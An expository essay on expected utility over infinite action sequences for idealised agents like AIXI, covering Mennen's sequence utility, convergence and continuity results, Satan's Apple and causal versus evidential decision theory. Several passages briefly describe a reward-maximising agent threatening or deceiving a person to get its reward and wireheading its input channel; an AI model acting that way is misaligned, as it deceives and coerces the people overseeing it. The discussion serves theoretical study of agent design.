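# Expected utility over infinite action sequences and causal decision theory

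## What is utility over infinite action sequences, and what is causal decision theory?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks its options by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Most textbook examples involve a single choice, but an agent that acts forever, choosing again after each observation, never reaches a final outcome to score. One proposal is for its utility function to score the entire infinite sequence of its actions, together with the world in which it takes them.

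Causal decision theory is about which probabilities an agent should use when averaging utility. On this view, an agent should judge an action by what it would cause, and disregard what it merely indicates about things the agent can't influence. Evidential decision theorists count both. The proposal about infinite sequences comes from the mathematics of idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and the dispute about probabilities comes from philosophy. The two are connected because an agent that scores infinite sequences still has to average over the worlds it might be in, so it has to choose which probabilities to use.

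### Actions, percepts and a world program

Consider a world that consists of a button and a lamp. At every step the agent either presses the button or waits, and then sees whether the lamp is on. Three lines of program describe this world completely:

```
lamp = off
loop forever:  read action;  if action is "press", flip lamp
               print lamp
```

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action, $a_t$, and then observes a percept, $e_t$, which here is "on" or "off". The sequence $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots$ is called the history. A policy, $\pi$, gives the next action for every possible finite history. A world program, $q$, like the one above, takes actions as input and returns percepts. The agent does not know which program it faces, so each $q$ is one hypothesis about the world.

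Suppose an agent follows the policy "press if the lamp was off at the last look, or if there has been no look yet; otherwise wait". In the lamp world, the agent presses once, then waits forever because it sees "on" at every look. Its action sequence, the infinite list of actions it actually performs, is press, wait, wait, wait and so on. In a world with a broken lamp, whose program prints "off" whatever it reads, the same policy makes the agent press forever.

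With a given deterministic program, though, the policy can yield only one sequence. The history is empty at the start, so the policy fixes $a_1$. The program turns $a_1$ into a definite $e_1$. The only possible history at step 2 is then $a_1 e_1$, which fixes $a_2$, and so on without end. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the policy and program as two Turing machines (idealised computers) that share two tapes. Each machine can read what the other writes but not the other's working memory. A machine must write a symbol before the other can read it, so no percept depends on a later action. Below, $a^{\pi q}$ is the infinite action sequence that policy $\pi$ performs in program $q$.

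A policy specifies more than the sequence it produces. The policy above also covers the case in which the lamp goes out by itself after a "wait", which never happens in the lamp world. A second policy that differs only in that case therefore produces the same sequence in the lamp world.

### Three things a utility function can score

The best-known idealised agent of this kind, AIXI, scores rewards. Hutter, who designed it, splits each percept into an ordinary observation and a number, the reward, and has the agent choose the actions with the highest expected sum of rewards over its lifetime. AIXI starts out ignorant of its world. It keeps every program that agrees with its history so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the keeping of every consistent hypothesis to Epicurus and the preference for simple ones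 to Ockham; Ray Solomonoff joined the two in a single probability distribution, and Richard Bellman's equations supply the planning. AIXI is a mathematical definition and nobody can build it, since no algorithm computes its choices exactly in finite time. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, its choice at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big(r(e_k)+\dots+r(e_m)\big)\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

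Here $r(e)$ is the reward in percept $e$, $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits, and the last sum runs over the programs that output exactly the percepts $e_1 \dots e_m$ when given the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$. The maxima represent the agent's choices, and the sums over percepts cover the percepts it might receive in response.

An agent that maximises reward pursues only the reward, not the goals that the reward is meant to represent. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 post, Anja Heinisch imagines an AIXI that earns a reward whenever Bob pushes a button. If the agent is clever enough, it can threaten Bob, deceive him or get somebody else to push the button instead of furthering his goals. Heinisch replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function on the whole history of actions and percepts. Rewards are a special case, because such a function can add up the rewards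 in the history. But somebody has to write the function down in advance, and Heinisch concedes that recognising and describing the patterns people value is the really hard part. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) have since given utility functions on histories a rigorous treatment in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

A history still contains only what the agent did and saw. Suppose the button in the lamp world also rings a bell in a distant house, where the agent can't hear it. A program for this world can count the rings in a variable it never prints. Given the same actions, this program and the one without the bell return the same percepts, so the histories are identical. A utility function on histories must therefore give both worlds the same score, even if the only purpose of pressing the button was to wake the person in the house.

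Alex Mennen, in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012, with the spelling of the original), therefore proposed a third domain, a world program together with an action sequence. The reason is short. The program and the actions together determine everything that happens, percepts included, so a function $U(q, a_1 a_2 \dots)$ can depend on any fact about the world, observed or not. This sequence utility gets into the AIXI formula in two steps. In the formula above, the sum of rewards stands outside the sum over programs. Moving it inside changes nothing, since the rewards are the same for every program in that sum. Once it is inside, $U$ can take its place:

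$$\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Mennen's claim that this formulation leaves no danger of wireheading (seizing control of one's own input channel to observe only good things) is too strong. An agent with this utility function has no reason to prefer a world that only looks good, provided that $U$ scores such worlds correctly. That requires defining $U$ so that it picks out the lamp, or the sleeper in the distant house, in the workings of an arbitrary program. Heinisch's hard question therefore remains, but it now applies to programs instead of histories.

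The third domain also adds less than it appears to. For a finite lifetime, one can convert any $U(q, a_{1:m})$ into a utility function on histories that ranks all policies the same way. Each history's score is the average of $U$ over the programs that agree with it, weighted by $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Suppose there are only two programs, and the one with a bell is two bits longer than the one without, so their weights are in the ratio 1 to 4. If $U$ is 1 when the bell rings and 0 otherwise, every history with a press in it scores 1/5. An agent with this history function behaves exactly like one with Mennen's utility function. The third domain does, however, keep values and beliefs separate. The 1 and the 0 are values, while the 1/5 mixes values with beliefs, so anyone who changes the beliefs has to work out a new history function. This separation makes the proposal useful for decision theory, where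 the argument is about which beliefs belong in the calculation.

### The expected utility of a policy

A fixed lifetime fits Mennen's reasoning badly. If the agent goes on acting after step $m$, then the first $m$ actions no longer determine everything that happens, and $U$ is missing part of its input. Hutter's AIXI deals with an open-ended life by looking ahead to some very distant step and ignoring the rest. Mennen let the sequence run to infinity. The nested maxima and sums then give way to a comparison of whole policies, and the expected utility of a policy $\pi$ is

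$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\;U\big(q,\,a^{\pi q}\big)$$

Running a policy $\pi$ in a world program $q$ produces a single infinite action sequence $a^{\pi q}$, and $U$ assigns a score to the program and sequence together. The policy's expected utility is the sum of these scores over all world programs, with each score multiplied by the program's weight.

The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the probability that fair coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, produce $q$. A program of 20 bits gets eight times the weight of a program of 23 bits. There are infinitely many programs, but their weights sum to at most 1, because no valid program in the formalism is the beginning of another. The weights don't need to sum to exactly 1, since rescaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of policies. For the same reason, they don't need to be rescaled when the agent learns something. After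 the agent has pressed and seen "on", it rules out the broken-lamp program and every other program that would have returned something else, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

For example, suppose a lit lamp at step $t$ adds $2^{-t}$ to utility, so the agent values early light more than late light. Suppose also that the only possibilities are the working lamp, at 20 bits, and the broken lamp, at 21 bits. With the working lamp, the policy described earlier keeps the lamp on forever and scores $1/2+1/4+1/8+\dots=1$. A policy of pressing at every step lights it only at odd steps and scores $1/2+1/8+1/32+\dots=2/3$. Both policies score 0 with the broken lamp. The expected utility is therefore $2^{-20}$ for the first policy and $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2^{-20}$ for the second, so the first is better.

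Mennen assumes that $U$ is bounded, because otherwise the scores can grow faster than the weights shrink and the sum may not converge. Even if $U$ is bounded, there may be no best policy unless $U$ is also continuous.

Another difficulty is that some programs respond to a few actions and then compute for ever without printing another percept, so the policy never gets a complete history to respond to. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can identify which programs will fall silent in this way, so these programs cannot simply be excluded. One option is to treat the silence as the agent's death and assign utilities to finite histories as well. In Wyeth and Hutter's example of this approach, action 1 always earns a reward of 1, while action 2 earns 2 but carries a one-half chance of termination each time. With rewards at step $t$ multiplied by $2^{-t}$, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and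 always choosing 2 is worth 2/3. Their other option is to treat the silence as ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that silence tends to coincide with a chance of death. The problem does not arise for programs that keep answering for ever, such as the lamp programs.

In the formula, a program's weight does not depend on which policy the agent is considering, and the comparison with causal decision theory depends on this fact. The fixed weights reflect a view of the agent as separate from its world, interacting with it only through actions and percepts. Such an agent is usually called dualistic. Heinisch notes that AIXI has to be dualistic because it is not computable, so none of the programs it considers can contain it.

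### Causal and evidential decision theory

Real agents are embedded in the world they act on, and the facts that shape their surroundings may also shape their choices. Their actions can therefore change the world and also be evidence about it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of looking at cat pictures online, which may be both a way to procrastinate and evidence of bad air in the room.

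Their model of a single choice has three variables. The hidden state $s$ is a fact the agent cannot observe. It may influence the action $a$, and together with the action it influences the percept $e$, which has utility $u(e)$. Drawn as a diagram, the model has arrows from $s$ to $a$, from $s$ to $e$ and from $a$ to $e$, and the joint probability splits into one factor per variable:

$$P(s,a,e)=P(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,P(e\mid s,a)$$

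Both theories rank actions by expected utility, and they differ in a single term. Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the news that the agent takes the action:

$$\sum_{e}u(e)\,P(e\mid a),\qquad P(e\mid a)=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds the belief about the hidden state fixed:

$$\sum_{e}u(e)\,P(e\mid do(a)),\qquad P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

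$do(a)$ comes from Judea Pearl's calculus of causality and stands for an intervention, an action set from outside the model. We compute its effect by deleting the factor $P(a\mid s)$, which describes how the hidden state influences the action, and substituting the chosen value of $a$ wherever else the action occurs. In the diagram, this removes every arrow into $a$ but keeps the arrow from $a$ to $e$, so the action still affects $e$ but no longer carries information about what normally causes it.

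Everitt and colleagues show the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. The agent can pet a kitten, which it would enjoy. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of people carry the parasite, and that 90% of carriers and 50% of non-carriers pet kittens. By Bayes' rule, the probability of carrying the parasite is about 17% given petting and about 2% given not petting. An agent that follows EDT uses these two probabilities, so it does not pet the kitten if the symptoms are bad enough. An agent that follows CDT uses 10% in both cases, because petting does not give anyone the parasite, so it pets the kitten. If carriers and non-carriers were equally likely to pet kittens, $P(s\mid a)$ would equal $P(s)$ and the two theories would agree.

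The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast between causal and evidential decision theory as one between efficacy and auspiciousness. A good decision aims to produce a good outcome, and evidence of a good outcome is no substitute. A follower of evidential decision theory can answer that an action carries information about hidden states if it is more likely under some of them than others, and that ignoring information seems a strange ideal of rationality. Causal decision theory also faces a conceptual objection. Wolfgang Schwarz remarks in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that probabilistic independence has a clean definition, whereas many philosophers regard causal influence as obscure, and that it would be convenient to keep causation out of the theory of choice.

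CDT has several formulations. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished the two theories in 1978, used the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to do this, that would happen". The formula above follows Brian Skyrms, who separated the factors an agent may influence from those it may not and averaged over the latter using their unconditional probabilities. David Lewis averaged over what he called dependency hypotheses, each a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present actions. His formula is $\sum_K P(K)\,u(K, a)$, where $K$ is a dependency hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions give equivalent advice wherever their background assumptions hold.

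### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous case of disagreement, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and an opaque box containing either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all of this, and nothing it does now can change what is in the boxes.

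| Payoff in dollars | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The content of the opaque box is the hidden state. An agent that follows EDT takes one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. An agent that follows CDT takes both, because the choice has no causal influence on the content, and in either column of the table the lower row is better by a thousand dollars.

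One-boxers point out that people who take one box almost always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both almost always leave with a thousand, and by stipulation the only goal is money. Two-boxers reply that the comparison is unfair. Schwarz sets out their analogy with air travel, in which business class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a more expensive ticket makes nobody rich. On this view, the successful one-boxers had a million in front of them before they chose, and they gave up an extra thousand dollars. A second argument for taking both boxes imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, and an agent that knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend seems to have little excuse for doing otherwise. The one-boxer's best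 answer is to point again to how much money each group leaves with, and the argument has not moved past this point for decades. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% one.

The structure of the problem requires only that $P(s\mid a)$ differ from $P(s)$ for some state $s$ that affects the payoff and that the action $a$ does not cause, so the predictor need not be near-perfect. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is fairly common, since employers predict whether their staff will be trustworthy and spouses predict whether their partners will be faithful. When the stakes are high enough, a forecast only somewhat better than chance is enough for the two theories to recommend different actions.

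## When does a best infinite sequence exist, and does choosing step by step reach it?

The expected utility of a policy is a sum over infinitely many world programs, which may not have a value. Even if every policy has a definite expected utility, there may be no policy with the highest one, just as there is no largest number below 1. If a best policy does exist, an agent that chooses one action at a time may never carry it out. Restrictions on the utility function prevent all these failures, but they also limit what the agent can care about.

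### Unbounded utility

Suppose that each percept is a whole number and that utility equals the first number the agent sees. One world program prints $10^{10}$. Another prints $10^{10^{10}}$, a one followed by ten billion zeros, and is only a few characters longer. If those characters take up 24 bits, the second program's weight is about 17 million times smaller, but its utility is larger by a factor with almost ten billion digits. Adding another exponent takes a few more characters and increases the utility by an even larger factor. The terms of the expected utility sum therefore keep growing, so the sum has no finite value.

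Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved a general version of this result. He assumes that the agent gives positive probability to every computable world, meaning every rule an algorithm can use to turn the actions so far into the next percept. An algorithm must also be able to compute a positive lower bound on each world's probability from the text of that world's program. The weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ meet this condition. Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of percepts, and it is unbounded. For some percept sequences, an algorithm can compute from a finite beginning a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues, and these minimums can be arbitrarily high.

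The proof relies on the fact that short programs can compute very large numbers. In a numbered list of all programs, let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ computes. No computable function stays above $B(n)$ for all large $n$. For each program in the list, de Blanc constructs a world that repeats the percepts the agent has already seen, runs the program to get a number $N$, searches for a continuation with a guaranteed utility of at least $N$, and prints it whatever the agent does. The probabilities of these worlds have computable lower bounds, so $B(n)$ exceeds the reciprocal of the bound for infinitely many $n$. Each time it does, some world's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

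These worlds ignore the agent's actions, so the same terms appear in every policy's expected utility. They also agree with everything the agent has seen, so no amount of evidence rules them out. Every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined, so the agent has no basis for choosing between policies. De Blanc's earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), reaches a similar result for a simpler setting in which the environment turns one number into another. In that setting, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

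De Blanc considers several ways out. The agent could ignore some computable worlds or have a utility function that no algorithm computes. His example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the $i$-th program in a list has weight $2^{-i}$, expected utility is finite, because the $i$-th program can't produce a sequence whose complexity is much greater than the logarithm of $i$. But it's hard to think of anyone who would want an agent to maximise complexity. He says the simplest approach may be to bound the utility function.

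The theorem does not apply directly to sequence utility, which is not a function of percepts. De Blanc leaves open how far it generalises, but the construction does not seem to depend on percepts. For example, if utility is the number of happy people in the world, a short program can compute a huge number and then simulate that many happy people. The rest of this section therefore assumes, as Mennen does, that $U$ is bounded.

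### World programs that fall silent

Wyeth and Hutter study the probability that goes missing from an agent's predictions when world programs stop printing percepts. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.8 to a certain history, and that the next percept can only be "on" or "off". It gives 0.5 to the history followed by "on" and 0.2 to the history followed by "off". The missing 0.1 belongs to programs that agree with the history so far and then print nothing more. In general, if $P(h)$ is the probability that the agent's life begins with history $h$, and $a$ is the policy's next action, the missing probability at $h$ is

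$$L(h)=P(h)-\sum_{e}P(h\,a\,e)$$

Probabilities with gaps of this kind form what mathematicians call a semimeasure.

If we interpret silence as death, $L(h)$ is the probability that the agent dies after $h$. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits this interpretation, and it gives each finite history $h$ probability $L(h)$. Expected utility is then an ordinary average over these histories. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0.

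This makes the zero point of the reward scale important. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is as bad as the worst possible life. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, death is as good as the best possible life, and the paper proves that an agent that knows its environment will seek it. For an agent that could not die, the subtraction would not change any choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the death interpretation and applies it to policies as well as environments, so that a policy that fails to produce an action also ends the agent's life.

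If silence means ignorance instead, a silent program is a predictor that has stopped making predictions, and the missing 0.1 could belong to "on", to "off" or partly to each. This gives a set of probability distributions instead of one. Wyeth and Hutter suggest a pessimistic rule, which values a policy at the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it. They prove that if rewards are never negative and can be 0, this rule gives the same values as AIXI's standard formula, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, as death does.

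The two interpretations can recommend different actions if no reward is 0. The agent described earlier can earn 1 safely at each step, or 2 with a one-half chance of termination. On the death interpretation, the safe policy is worth 1 after discounting and the risky policy is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. On the ignorance interpretation, the worst that can follow termination is a reward of 1 at every step. The risky policy then guarantees at least 1 in total, and the chances of earning 2 add another 1/3. This makes it worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

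Pessimistic values are easier to approximate. If the utility function is continuous, and an algorithm can approximate both it and the probabilities from below, then an algorithm can also approximate the pessimistic value of the best policy from below. On the death interpretation with negative rewards, the best policy's value cannot in general be approximated this way. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. Another option, proposed by Solomonoff, is to ignore silent programs at each step and scale up the probabilities of the rest.

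For sequence utility, taking silent programs literally seems more natural, because each $q$ in $U(q, a_1a_2\dots)$ already represents a possible world. We would then have to define $U$ for finite action sequences too. These scores needn't resemble the value of death, since a program may go on simulating a populated world without ever printing another percept, and $U$ can depend on what happens there.

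### Waiting for ever

Even if $U$ is bounded and every program keeps producing outputs, there may be no best policy. In Mennen's example, the agent has two actions, "a" and "b". Its utility is 0 if it chooses "a" forever, and $1-1/n$ if it first chooses "b" at step $n$. Its utility doesn't depend on the world program or on any action after the first "b".

| Step of the first "b" | Utility |
|---|---|
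| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |
| never | 0 |

The agent can get as close to 1 as it likes but can't reach it. The number 1 is the supremum of the available utilities, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. An agent that acts step by step judges each action by the supremum of what could still follow:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\;\sup_{\pi}\;\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,U\big(q,a^{\pi q}\big)$$

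Here the supremum ranges over the policies that agree with the history so far and choose $a_k$ next, and the sum ranges over the programs that agree with the history. At step $k$, choosing "b" gives the agent $1-1/k$. Choosing "a" leaves open every later opportunity to choose "b", and the supremum of their values is 1. The agent therefore chooses "a" at every step and ends up with 0.

Waiting one more step never reduces how much utility the agent can still get. Even after a million steps, it can get a utility as close to 1 as it likes. Wyeth and Hutter give the same example with a single undiscounted reward of $1-1/t$, and remark that it is certainly wise to take the reward eventually but always better to take it one step later.

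The formula goes wrong because the supremum does not predict what the agent will do. The agent waits because a later "b" would be better, but it will use the same formula later and wait again. Replacing the supremum with a forecast does not help in this example, because no forecast is consistent with the choices that would follow from it. An agent that forecasts its own choices would choose "b" at any step from the second onwards if and only if it expected never to choose "b" later. If it would choose "b" at such a step $m$, it would never choose "b" after that, but then it should choose "b" at step $m+1$ if it got that far. If it would never choose "b", it should choose "b" at the second step.

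Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a similar case with unbounded utility. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and so on. The man accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. They argue that his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

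They also describe a case in which a best sequence exists and the agent can still miss it. Fred must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Always saying "1" would win the prize, but no single answer affects whether there are infinitely many "1"s, so Fred is indifferent each time. If he always settles the tie by saying "0", he gets nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues think Fred is irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him more likely to say "1". If he could not, none of his decisions is irrational. They deny that a series of choices can be irrational when every choice in it is rational, because people only face particular decisions at particular times.

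### Continuous utility

Mennen rules out both problems by requiring $U$ to be continuous. A list of action sequences converges to a limit if, for every step $k$, all but finitely many of them have the same $k$-th action as the limit. $U$ is continuous if, in every world program, the utilities of the sequences in any such list approach the utility of the limit. In the waiting example, $U$ is not continuous. The sequences in which the agent first chooses "b" at step 2, 3, 4 and so on converge to "a" forever, and their utilities approach 1, but "a" forever has utility 0. If we changed that 0 to 1, $U$ would be continuous. Waiting forever would then be the best sequence, and the step-by-step agent would carry it out.

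Mennen proves that if $U$ is bounded and continuous, then some policy maximizes expected utility and the step-by-step formula produces such a policy.

The first part shows that the agent's policy is the limit of policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum. A policy is a list of actions, one for each possible finite history. If we fix the agent's choice for the first history, we can still get as close as we like to the overall supremum by choosing suitable actions for the remaining histories, because the agent chose the action with the highest supremum. The same is true if we fix its choices for the first $n$ histories. So for each $n$ there is a policy $\pi_n$ that agrees with the agent on the first $n$ histories and has an expected utility within $1/n$ of the supremum. This part doesn't need continuity. In the waiting example, $\pi_n$ waits for a long time and then chooses "b".

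The second part shows that the expected utilities of the $\pi_n$ converge to the agent's expected utility. In any program, the first $k$ actions depend on only $k$ histories, and from some $n$ on, $\pi_n$ takes the same action as the agent after each of them. The action sequences of the $\pi_n$ therefore converge to the agent's sequence in every program, and by continuity their utilities converge to the utility of that sequence. Convergence may be slower in some of the infinitely many programs than in others, but finitely many carry almost all the weight, and since $U$ is bounded, the rest can hardly affect the sum. The expected utilities of the $\pi_n$ also converge to the supremum, so the agent's expected utility equals the supremum.

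*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) gives another proof that a best policy exists. It defines the distance between two policies as $e^{-T}$, where $T$ is the first step at which they can differ. With this distance, the set of all policies is compact, which roughly means that finitely many policies can approximate all the others to any given accuracy. Discounted reward is continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument for continuous utility functions on histories. The compactness argument shows that a best policy exists but, unlike Mennen's proof, does not show that choosing step by step leads to one.

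Discounted reward meets the condition because distant steps hardly count. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent can then earn at most $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$ in total, and at most $10\times0.9^{50}$, or about 0.05, after the first 50 steps. If two action sequences agree for 50 steps, then in any given program they also produce the same percepts for those steps, so their utilities differ by at most about 0.05. If they agree for 100 steps, the difference is less than 0.0003.

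If the agent has finitely many actions to choose from, continuity requires that for any amount, however small, each world program has a step after which the agent's actions can't change utility by more than that amount. That step may come much later in one program than in another, and utility need not be discounted at a fixed rate. Continuity is still a strong requirement. It excludes an agent that cares about the long-run share of time that a lamp is lit, because the first billion steps make no difference to that share.

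The condition is also stricter than necessary. The waiting example fails because utility drops in the limit, but an upward jump is harmless. If utility is 1 for choosing "a" forever and 0 for everything else, $U$ is discontinuous, yet a best sequence exists and the step-by-step agent follows it. The second part of Mennen's proof still works if we assume only that when action sequences converge to a limit, the limit's utility is at least the value their utilities approach.

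### Satan's Apple

In the waiting example, the agent misses a gain but ends up no worse off than if it had chosen "b" at once. Arntzenius and colleagues devised a case in which the result is a disaster. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She can eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) gives the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and gives expulsion a value of −10. Each offer takes half as long as the one before, so all of them are over in two minutes.

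Eve considers the first piece. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, she will be expelled anyway, and if she is going to take only finitely many others, one more will not get her expelled. Either way, she is better off by 1/2 if she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with $1-10=-9$. She would have had 0 if she had refused them all, and about 0.999 if she had taken only the first ten.

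Unlike the waiting example, this one does not depend on false optimism about later choices, since taking the piece is better whatever Eve does later. But the utility function is discontinuous here too. The sequences "take the first $n$ pieces, then stop" converge to "take every piece", and their utilities approach 1, while the utility of the limit is −9. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper about such cases, calls this discontinuity at infinity and points out that the agents are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money. Eve's preferences have no obvious defect, although philosophers usually take such vulnerability as a sign of defective preferences.

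Arntzenius and colleagues consider what would happen if Eve had to decide about all the pieces at once. Satan's argument would then fail. It shows that adding any missing piece would improve a plan, so if there were finitely many plans, the best one would include every piece. But with infinitely many plans there may be no best one, and here there isn't. Eve should take some large finite number of pieces, though no particular number is the right one.

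They use the same point to defend unbounded utility against a well-known argument. A coin is tossed until it lands tails. One bet wins \$3 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and loses \$1 if tails never comes. The next wins \$9 if the first tails comes on toss 2 and loses \$4 if it comes on toss 1, and the stakes keep rising in this way. Every bet has a positive expected value, but someone who takes them all is certain to lose exactly \$1. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that it can be rational to accept each bet on its own without being rational to accept all of them. If so, the sure loss does not show that utility must be bounded. This reply does not affect De Blanc's argument, because that argument concerns the expected utility of a single policy.

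When Eve decides about one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself irrevocably to a plan. If she can, her position is the same as if she were deciding about all the pieces at once. If she can't, she has to consider how taking a piece would influence her later choices. If taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that no choice influences any other, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. A plan to stop after a million doesn't help, because she will have a good reason to abandon it when Satan offers her the next piece. They attribute her misfortune to her inability to bind herself, not to irrationality.

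Meacham rejects this defence, which relies on the principle that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In his view, an agent who can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different decision, and success in that decision is irrelevant to the original one. He accepts a weaker principle, that a result does not count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories do avoid this one, such as what he calls cohesive decision theory, on which an agent should do at each point what it would have bound itself to do at the start. I think Meacham's objection succeeds against the general principle, but cohesive decision theory only partly solves Eve's problem. There is no best plan for her to have bound herself to, so the theory has to allow any plan that is good enough. As Meacham acknowledges,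 it therefore permits her to stop at some point but does not require her to.

### Fixing a policy at the first step

Mennen's own remedy for discontinuous utility functions works in a similar way, but it settles on a single plan. At step 1, the agent picks a tiny number $\varepsilon$ and any policy $\pi^*$ with

$$EU(\pi^*)>\sup_{\pi}EU(\pi)-\varepsilon$$

The agent then follows $\pi^*$ forever, so it loses less than $\varepsilon$ of the expected utility it could have had. In the waiting example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, it could choose "b" at step 101, for a utility of about 0.9901. In Satan's Apple with $\varepsilon=0.001$, it could take the first ten pieces and refuse the rest.

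The agent must choose its policy only once. If it chose a new policy within 0.01 of the supremum at every step, it could always pick one that waits a little longer, and it would again wait for ever. The remedy therefore requires the agent to bind itself to its first choice, and it meets the same objection as Eve's plan to stop after a million pieces. At step 101, waiting one more step would be slightly better, so an agent that reconsiders has a reason to wait. The designer of an idealised agent can remove the problem by defining the agent as one that never reconsiders, but that doesn't help a person who can't make such a commitment.

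In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that binding oneself to a plan fails if there is any constant, independent chance of a slip. If Eve resolves to refuse every remaining piece but has a one in ten million chance of taking each one anyway, then with probability 1 she will take infinitely many and have to leave the Garden. In the waiting example, the same chance of a slip would help the agent. It would eventually choose "b" by accident, probably after millions of steps, and its expected utility would be above 0.99999.

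These failures occur under both causal and evidential decision theory. In the waiting example, there is no hidden state for an action to be evidence about, so both theories assign the same values. In Meacham's version of Satan's Apple, each of Eve's choices is causally and evidentially independent of the others, so a follower of either theory takes every piece.

Evidential and causal decision theory can differ on what Eve should do if her choices are evidence about one another. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine replacing her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. If adviser 37 thinks that the others are like him, then refusing his piece makes him more confident that they will refuse theirs. This is a reason to refuse under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, since his choice doesn't influence theirs. Weak evidence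 would be enough. In Meacham's version, the tenth piece adds about 0.001 to Eve's utility and expulsion subtracts 10. Leaving aside what a refusal indicates about how much apple Eve will get, refusing that piece has the higher evidential expected utility if it lowers the probability of expulsion by more than about one in ten thousand.

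## Can such a utility function evaluate sequences the agent will not carry out?

An agent that compares courses of action has to value many that it will never take, and its history contains no record of how those would have turned out. A sequence utility $U(q, a_1a_2\dots)$ still assigns them values, because they are in its domain. But each value should depend on what would happen if the agent acted that way, and this has to be worked out before $U$ can be applied. In Mennen's proposal, the world program does this.

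### Running the program again

In the lamp world, pressing the button flips the lamp, and a lit lamp at step $t$ adds $2^{-t}$ to utility. Suppose the agent will press once and then wait forever. We can still feed other actions to the same program, observe what it does, and calculate the utility of the result.

| Actions fed to the program | Lamp | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| press, then wait forever | on at every step | 1 |
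| wait, press, then wait forever | off once, then on | 1/2 |
| press at every step | on at odd steps | 2/3 |
| wait forever | off at every step | 0 |

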